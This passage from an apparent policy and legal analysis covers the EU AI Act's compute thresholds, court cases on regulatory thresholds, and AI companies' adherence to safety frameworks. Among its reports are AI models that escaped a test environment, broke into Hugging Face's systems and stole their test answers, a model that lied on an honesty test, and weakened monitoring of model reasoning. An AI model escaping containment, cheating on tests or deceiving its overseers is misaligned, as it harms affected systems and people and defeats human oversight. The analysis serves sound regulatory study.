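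In spring 2026 the European Commission described the threshold as "currently under review" on its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had by then urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

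The legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 threshold in place. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then. If it adopted one in December 2026, Parliament and the Council would normally have until March 2027 to object.

### What delay costs

If the threshold should be higher, delay in raising it costs providers money and takes up the AI Office's time. On the rough figures above, about 70 models exceed 10^25 and perhaps 30 exceed 10^26, so some 40 models may be in the class only because the Commission has not raised the threshold. Their providers bear all the duties in Article 55, even if the models are years behind the leaders. Maldonado calls this a "compliance tax" and adds that it makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted. The extra models also give the AI Office more reports to read, leaving it less time for the models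 most likely to be dangerous.

If the threshold should be lower, delay in lowering it leaves capable models outside the class. Their providers have no duty under Article 55 to look for systemic risks or protect the models from theft, and the Commission may learn of a danger only after release, which can be too late for an open model. The resulting harm is much harder to estimate than the burden of unnecessary paperwork because it depends on rare events, but it could be far larger.

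Raising the threshold would help with the first problem and worsen the second, so the Commission would have to designate more models at the same time. It could start designating them before any delegated act. It could also accept more rebuttals from providers of models above 10^25, but the Act allows these only "exceptionally", which is an awkward basis for exempting 40 models.

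## Can companies tell in advance what the law requires?

Every company can know whether a threshold covers it, even if the threshold picks out the wrong models. EU courts treat legal certainty as a separate requirement. A rule must be clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects, and the courts are strictest about rules that can cost people money. But a rule can meet this requirement and still leave room for argument. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis of a judgment on the Digital Services Act, notes that rules need not "remove all doubt as to their interpretation".

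The AI Act could be clear to companies on some questions and unclear on others. A company has to work out whether its model is general-purpose, whether it falls in the systemic-risk class, whether the company is legally its provider, and what the duties require. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines deal mainly with whom and what the Act covers, and leave the content of the duties to the code of practice.

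### Which models are general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model would give companies little certainty on its own, because nobody could say how many tasks make "a wide range". The European Commission therefore added the indicative criterion that ESM3 seems not to meet, which requires both 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language. Language includes speech and computer code, and models that turn text into images or video can also qualify.

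The figure of 10^23 comes from the preamble's remark about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and calculated that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For two of the eight, parameters and compute give opposite answers. One has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens, and the other has only 600 million parameters but learned from 36 trillion:

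6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

6 × (6 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger model falls short of the guidelines' threshold and the smaller one exceeds it, although the preamble's parameter count suggests the reverse.

The criterion also has exceptions in both directions. A model above the 10^23 threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it may still count if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's examples of narrow models include ones that transcribe speech, play chess or sharpen images, which are easy to classify. A model trained only to write software would be harder to classify, because its provider could call programming a single task, while the Commission could reply that a program can do almost anything. Alder's model is clearly general-purpose, because it is a chatbot trained with more than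 100 times the threshold.

### Which operations count

The guidelines define training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Compute used to produce private synthetic data therefore counts only towards the 10^25 threshold.

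Even under the broader count, a provider can leave out failed experiments that only taught its staff what to avoid, the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. But if it builds a new model from the weights of an old one, it has to add the compute that went into the old one.

The guidelines on counting training compute are fairly precise but leave gaps. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the lost work contributes nothing to the finished model, so the general rule suggests leaving it out. But a provider that estimates compute from chip-hours would normally include it, because the chips were running. The guidelines allow estimates made either way.

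Providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins and keep tracking it afterwards, including after release. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose Alder released its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then spent 4 × 10^23 on an update every three months. The third update would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and a model that customers had been using for nine months would become a systemic-risk model. Alder could predict this only if it kept a running total that included the updates.

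### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies further train existing models for their own purposes. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

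Developers often keep that figure secret. If the modifying company cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

| Original model | Its training compute | Limit if the modifier knows this | Limit if it does not |
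|---|---|---|---|
| A systemic-risk model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alder's model without the later training | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| A small general-purpose model | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is much stricter for models just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A company that spent 10^23 FLOP adapting Alder's smaller model would be far below the limit if it knew the model's training compute, but at three times the limit if it did not. Alder could prevent this by telling its customers the model's training compute.

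Crossing the limit has modest consequences for an ordinary model, because the new provider's documentation only has to cover the changes it made. The consequences are severe for a systemic-risk model, because the company has to notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the limit at present, and wrote the rule mainly for the future.

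A modification that uses little compute can be more dangerous than one that uses a lot. Suppose a company spends a few thousand euros retraining an open systemic-risk model so that it stops refusing to help with weapons. The retraining uses far less than a third of the original compute, so it does not meet the indicative criterion. But it has probably changed the model's systemic risk significantly, which is the Commission's underlying test. The guidelines do not settle which test takes precedence.

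### What the guidelines are worth in a dispute

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court can read the Act differently. If the Court of Justice decided that a model trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose, its provider would have had the duties in Article 53 all along, even though the model did not meet the Commission's criterion.

The Commission is not fully bound by its guidelines either. Under settled EU case law, an institution that publishes guidelines on how it will use its powers cannot depart from them in a particular case without a good reason that is compatible with equal treatment. But the Commission has left itself plenty of discretion by calling its main criteria indicative, insisting that every case needs its own assessment, and reserving the right to amend or withdraw the text. It also cannot change what the Act means by publishing a mistaken reading of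 it.

A company that follows the guidelines in good faith but still breaks the law would probably not be fined, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. This protection leaves companies much better off than if they had only the statute to go by. The company would still have to start complying, perhaps after its product is already on sale.

Guidelines can also become outdated when the law changes. The July 2025 guidelines describe the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, but legislators abolished that power a year later.

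### Capability or risk

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the strictest class if it has high-impact capabilities. But the class is named for "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. So it is open to argument whether high-impact capabilities are enough, or whether a systemic risk must also exist.

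The Commission's guidelines take a middle course. They put a model in the systemic-risk class as soon as it has the relevant capabilities. Its provider can still argue that it presents no systemic risks, but cannot rely on safeguards to show this. That leaves providers with few arguments, because most of what would make a very capable model harmless, such as supplying it only to a few trusted customers, could itself count as a safeguard.

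The choice of reading also affects who bears the burden of proof. If systemic risk is part of the definition, the Commission should have to show it when designating a model that falls below the threshold. If the absence of systemic risk is only a defence, the provider has to prove that its model poses no such risk.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see no reason to count large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output as systemic only when one of the most advanced models causes it. They would instead consider the scale of the harm, whether it damages a group or institution beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread through connected systems. On that approach, a modest model might present a systemic risk if half of Europe's employers used it to screen applicants.

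The four criteria are closer to what most people would mean by "systemic", but they would make the law less predictable. A developer cannot know before release how many employers will adopt its model, and none of the criteria has a numerical threshold. They have merit as a guide to what a provider should assess, but would be hard to use in advance to determine which providers have the duties.

The existing capability test is also unclear, because a model must match or exceed "the most advanced models" and the Act does not specify how many models that phrase covers. The Commission says it will judge a model's position when the provider notifies it, considering benchmark results, including forecasts, and how far the model exceeds 10^25. Alder can calculate that its model is 10% over the threshold and several points behind the leaders on public tests, but it has no published cutoff to compare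 those results with.

Alder gets some procedural protection. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission must send Alder a draft decision and let it respond, and the final decision must give reasons. If the Commission published those reasons, with trade secrets removed, later providers could learn from them. But even a successful rebuttal takes effect only from the day the Commission notifies the provider.

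### Models that never leave the company

The Act's duties fall on a provider that places a model "on the market", which ordinarily means supplying it to somebody. AI companies also have models they never release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reports that, according to OpenAI, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act.

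The guidelines partly support that warning. They treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, says that models used only internally are generally not covered unless one of those conditions applies. The two largely agree on the law and differ mainly in which mistake they help companies avoid.

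*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments for and against the Act covering a company's internal use of AI. It identifies four ways to read Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, as covering internal use. The opposing arguments rely on two exemptions, one for models developed solely for scientific research and one for research and testing before a product reaches the market.

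Suppose Alder has a larger model that it does not sell. If Alder uses this model to screen job applicants in Paris, the guidelines cover it because the screening affects the applicants' rights. If Alder uses the model to generate training data for the product it sells, the answer depends on what "essential" means. Alder needed the larger model to build the product the way it did, but does not need it to serve customers each day.

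The most troubling case is a model used only for research that escapes from a test and steals Europeans' personal data. If the Act applies to the model only because the theft affected people's rights, the duty to assess the model's risks begins with the accident that the assessment was supposed to prevent. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, but neither the Act nor the guidelines state that criterion.

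California's law leaves much less doubt, because it covers a developer from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans a release.

### What the code's own terms mean

The code turns some of Article 55's broad standards into exact rules, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, but other parts of the code also need interpretation.

Commitment 8 is about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define and allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance) and to describe the allocation in its safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires the signatory to give the people who hold these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture".

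The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, finds that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification. It interprets the Code's wording much as a court would a statute, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and takes account of general principles such as proportionality. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

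Alder's position shows why such a study is needed. If its safety team has a dozen people, it needs to know whether the manager who decides how to control a risk can also assure the board that the controls work. A bank would normally separate the two jobs. A small developer might find that expensive and could argue that proportionality allows it to combine them.

A checklist should help, and the Commission can publish one far faster than legislators can amend a statute. But the study appeared more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so signatories had to design their management structures without it. The study is non-binding, the code it examines is voluntary, and the statute that the code explains is vague. None of the three guarantees that the Commission will accept a particular structure.

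### Thresholds and rebuttals in court

No EU court seems to have ruled yet on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Three cases under the EU's laws on large technology companies give some idea of how such disputes might go.

The closest case is ByteDance's. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control how businesses reach consumers online. Like the AI Act, it sets numerical thresholds that create a presumption, which a company can try to rebut. The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in September 2023, and ByteDance asked the General Court (2024) to annul the decision. It argued that TikTok did not yet have the entrenched and durable position the law requires, according to *Hearing*, a notice from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The General Court dismissed the action in July 2024.

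ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026. It was the first gatekeeper case to reach the EU's highest court, The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reported. On 15 October Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court but does not decide the case, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that ByteDance wanted raising doubts about the presumption to be enough to rebut it. The DMA's words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" seemed to require near certainty. Biondi proposed requiring a "high degree of plausibility". The opinion covers only part of the appeal, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

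This matters for the AI Act because the Commission's guidelines borrow the DMA's language. They require a provider's arguments to manifestly call the presumption into question, although the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52(2). If the court adopts Biondi's standard and applies it to AI, a single poor test result would not be enough for Alder, but a full set of results showing its model well behind the leaders might be.

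Zalando's case was about how to count users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with 45 million monthly users but does not prescribe a method for counting them. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the sale of other sellers' goods makes it a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site, but Zalando estimated from the value of other sellers' sales that only about 30 million of them counted towards the threshold.

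The General Court rejected that estimate in September 2025. According to the CJEU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. If a company cannot tell which operations count towards its training compute, a regulator might likewise be entitled to count them all.

Zalando also argued that a threshold without a counting method violated legal certainty. The legislators had expected the Commission to supply a method in a delegated act, but it had not. Zalando complained that some platforms reported visitors and others only logged-in customers. As A&L Goodbody explain, the court held that a platform has to choose a reliable method itself, one that does not underestimate its users. Neither the missing delegated act nor other platforms' failure to count properly made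 the rule uncertain.

A week later the same court annulled the DSA fee decisions because the Commission had put its counting method in the wrong kind of document. Together, the judgments suggest that the Commission may leave companies to find a method, but must use the proper procedure if it imposes one.

Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the ruling "maintains the uncertainty about user counts". Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice (Case C-724/25 P, according to eucrim's *GC*).

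Amazon challenged the threshold on different grounds, arguing that the DSA's strictest rules suited platforms that depend on advertising and spreading content, not online shops. The General Court (2025) considered its arguments about equal treatment and fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, and dismissed the action on 19 November 2025. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon said it intended to appeal. A court is therefore unlikely to strike down the 10^25 threshold for AI merely because it covers some models that are less dangerous than others.

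### How far the comparison holds

The General Court sided with the Commission in all three cases, so a company is unlikely to get the AI Act's threshold annulled as too uncertain. The threshold of 10^25 is in some ways clearer than the DSA's, because companies have two established methods for estimating compute and an annex that explains them, whereas Zalando had to devise its own way of counting users.

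The comparison is weaker for rebuttals. ByteDance had to show facts about its own position in the market, most of which it could look up. Alder has to compare its model with the best in the world, including some whose full test results only their developers have. The DMA also lets the Commission open a market investigation if a company's arguments are strong enough to warrant one, while Article 52 of the AI Act provides only for accepting or rejecting them. Article 52(2) requires a provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, so a court might set a higher standard than Biondi's.

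Most importantly, these companies all disputed whether they belonged in a regulated class, not what the duties meant. A court that tolerates some vagueness about who must assess systemic risks might tolerate much less about how to assess them when the Commission fines a company up to 3% of its turnover for doing it badly.

### The charge that the Act builds in uncertainty

In *Regulating Uncertainty* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), Carey argues that the Act makes uncertainty about AI's risks a permanent part of the law, which is a deeper problem than a few unclear terms. Financial regulators know what a systemic crisis looks like because they have lived through several, whereas the systemic risks of AI are still largely speculative. On Carey's account, the legislators did not know what the models might do, so they called the unknown dangers "systemic risk" and attached duties to that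 term.

Carey sees two further consequences. First, private companies decide what counts as a systemic risk, because they have to identify and assess it. Second, the Act ties systemic risk to models, although much of the harm arises in the products built on them. Those products may escape close supervision unless they fall into one of the Act's listed high-risk categories. Carey thinks the concept of systemic risk undermines the Act's aim of legal certainty, but does not want AI left unregulated.

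The second of these points concerns effectiveness more than certainty. The rest of the argument is serious, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts. A law can be clear about what people must do even when the facts are unclear. Maritime rules require every ship to keep a proper lookout, without listing what the lookout might see. Similarly, Article 55 can require Alder to search for dangers that nobody has yet identified. A closed list of dangers would be more certain, but it would excuse companies from looking for anything new.

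A provider can tell that it probably has these duties by counting operations, without understanding systemic risk. The legislators added the threshold for this reason, since few companies could apply the definition by themselves. The Zalando judgment also weakens Carey's complaint that the thresholds give too little guidance in advance, because the court expected companies to cope with much less guidance.

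But sailors know what a proper lookout is from centuries of practice and many court decisions. Developers have a few years of practice, disagree about which tests to trust, and have no decisions under Article 55 to learn from. Carey's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the duties themselves. A company that writes its own risk tiers knows what they are, but cannot know whether the Commission will find them good enough. Until the Commission or a court has decided some cases, a cautious provider will probably follow the code closely and do somewhat more than it thinks the law requires.

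## Do companies keep to codes and to their own safety frameworks?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows a code, because most of the evidence is what the company publishes about itself. The most systematic public test so far covers the commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023, which no statute backed.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question.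 They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores support the lower figure, since three companies earned two of the three available points and two others apparently earned one each, for a total of 8 out of 48. Companies also had a low average, 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Their highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but companies that didn't make any got those points automatically.

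A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, and a company might have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. High scores can also mislead. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

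The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the higher-scoring companies may have had less to change.

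### The 2026 grades

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For its summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
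|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades measure how close each company comes to the experts' idea of good practice, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that made many promises and broke some of them could score higher than one that made few and kept them all.

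Signing the EU's code does not seem to predict a good grade. Mistral, a full signatory, came last, and Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth. Mistral's low grade does not prove that it has broken the code. The Future of Life Institute advises it to publish a full safety framework, but signatories show theirs to the AI Office, so Mistral could have one that the public has not seen. Mistral also has until August 2027 to bring its older models into line with the Act.

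There seems to be no public study of whether signatories keep to the code. The frameworks and model reports that would help settle the question go to the AI Office, and companies publish at most summaries of them.

The experts directly examined companies' pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped them. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable alternative. But the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, so at least some of the retreat happened after these laws took effect.

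### Disputes over when a promise applies

Most safety frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which require the company to add safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists questions that remain open, including how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Until that question is settled, a company can argue that its promise to add safeguards does not apply yet.

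Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such disputes. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and has made some of the accusations, so the account is partly an accuser's.

Google had promised to evaluate a model again after "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.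 Google may well have tested it properly, but outsiders could not verify that.

xAI had set a figure, which should have left less to argue about. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. A precise number settles whether a model is above the line, but not which models the line is for.

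### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had consisted of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its core commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds.

According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as one reason that it put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous capabilities. When a test result can stop a company's development for six months, its staff have a strong reason to read a borderline result as a pass. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist,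 gave *TIME* a more commercial reason, that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics reply that a pledge is worth little if a company drops it when it becomes expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, whatever the company's founders wanted. The reviewers for the safety index said that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse its decision. Gallagher partly agrees with Kaplan, arguing that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Gallagher proposes minimum standards for every company.

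Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to stop companies from judging their own test results, but a weaker reason to abandon the pause, because an outside evaluator could judge the results without changing the pledge. Kaplan's objection is harder to answer, since even an honest pause lets less careful rivals move ahead. A company can respond by promising to pause only if its rivals do, but if they all make the same promise, each may wait for another to go first.

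SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. The law also seems not to have covered the pause pledge. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore remained voluntary, and the document that California can enforce contained fewer of them. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against this framework would probably pass the company.

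In the EU, a company cannot reduce its legal duties by rewriting its framework. Anthropic still has to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, and the code it signed forbids it from going ahead with a model if it judges the risks unacceptable. But Anthropic sets its own risk tiers, so it could in theory keep that commitment by judging fewer risks unacceptable, if it could justify this to the AI Office.

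### The first allegation under SB 53

On 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not certain that the model belonged in this category but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

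The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued a High rating also required safeguards against *misalignment*, which here means a model deceiving its developer, hiding what it can do or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before release.

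OpenAI had addressed the point in the safety report itself, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could take it to require safeguards whenever OpenAI used a model rated High for cybersecurity internally. It explained that it had meant to require them only if a model had High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, and it promised to make the wording clearer in future versions.

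Outside readers mostly disagreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent summary, had also said that the policy "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, so even a careful reader with no particular model in mind had some doubt.

Even on OpenAI's own reading, its answer is weak, because the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. According to the same safety report, US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. That makes a confident "no" harder to accept, though it does not prove autonomy, because human experts took part in the testing.

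OpenAI had some monitoring for models it used internally, but it was asynchronous, so it checked the model's work afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. The company acknowledged that this would not be enough to show that it had controlled the risks of internal use. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI's own report contains much of the evidence for a violation.

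A court would have to interpret a rule that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they also tend to read ambiguous penal rules in the defendant's favour, which would help OpenAI. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a framework. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publishing a clearer framework before it released the model, as the law allowed.

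OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public finding, settlement or lawsuit over this allegation, so whether the company broke the law remains unresolved.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The same framework came into dispute again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and stolen the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of risk. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

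The wording was again open to dispute. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading covered the break-in, but conceded that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but said it was carrying out a review and would publish a technical report.

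The break-in involved different models, so it does not show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the attack lasted about two and a half days, which looks like long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI's own reading of its framework now called for the safeguards it had said were unnecessary in February. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence from before the break-in, had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, it began using models widely. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all agentic uses of its Astra model for misalignment, including during training and evaluation, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity.

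### How voluntary statements become enforceable

California sued OpenAI over the break-in in mid-November 2026. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No law required OpenAI to give that assurance, but if the court accepts these claims, the assurance could help make the company liable.

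The older laws may also suit the state better than SB 53, whose penalty section provides only for fines, while this lawsuit also asks the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. The break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so it may fall outside much of SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

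SB 53 has its own rule against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that it may be hard to apply. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which someone could call misleading. But it explained in the same report which safeguards it thought it did not need, and why, so a prosecutor would struggle to call the statement deceptive. A company could avoid the rule altogether by publishing less, as long as it included what the law requires.

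The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power to act against deceptive business practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that falsely tells customers it monitors its models may therefore have broken federal law, even if it made the statement voluntarily. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm, whatever the company has promised.

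In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It does not seem to have announced any findings, and a subpoena is not an accusation. But Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so the possibility of enforcement may already matter to the company.

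When the European Commission sets a fine for a provider, it takes the provider's code commitments into account. If a signatory publicly explains how it meets those commitments, the Commission can compare the explanation with what it finds.

### OpenAI's account of its compliance

OpenAI published such an explanation in July 2026. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that the company had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later. The timing suggests OpenAI was thinking about its regulator, though it had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that month and had other reasons to reassure people.

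A company can describe every measure accurately and still leave the hardest judgements out of sight, because it defines many of the terms itself. Martino Lena, whose argument for a public taxonomy of such choices appeared in November 2026, gives three examples:

- When OpenAI tested the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted the model's refusals to answer as successes. This assumes that the model could have done the task but chose not to.
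- OpenAI reported that it had become harder to monitor Astra's reasoning, but released the model anyway. It relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment and said that it would accept no further loss of this kind.
- Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

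The refusals are the easiest to defend, because OpenAI chose to risk overestimating a danger rather than missing it. The decision about monitoring is more worrying, because OpenAI decided for itself how much loss of oversight was acceptable. Better tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but they could not determine what loss was acceptable.

Anthropic's decision may have been consistent with the EU code, which often requires independent evaluation but lets the company choose a suitable evaluator. Martino Lena accepts that all three decisions may be reasonable, but wants companies to be required to identify such decisions as choices.

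### Law, reputation and competition

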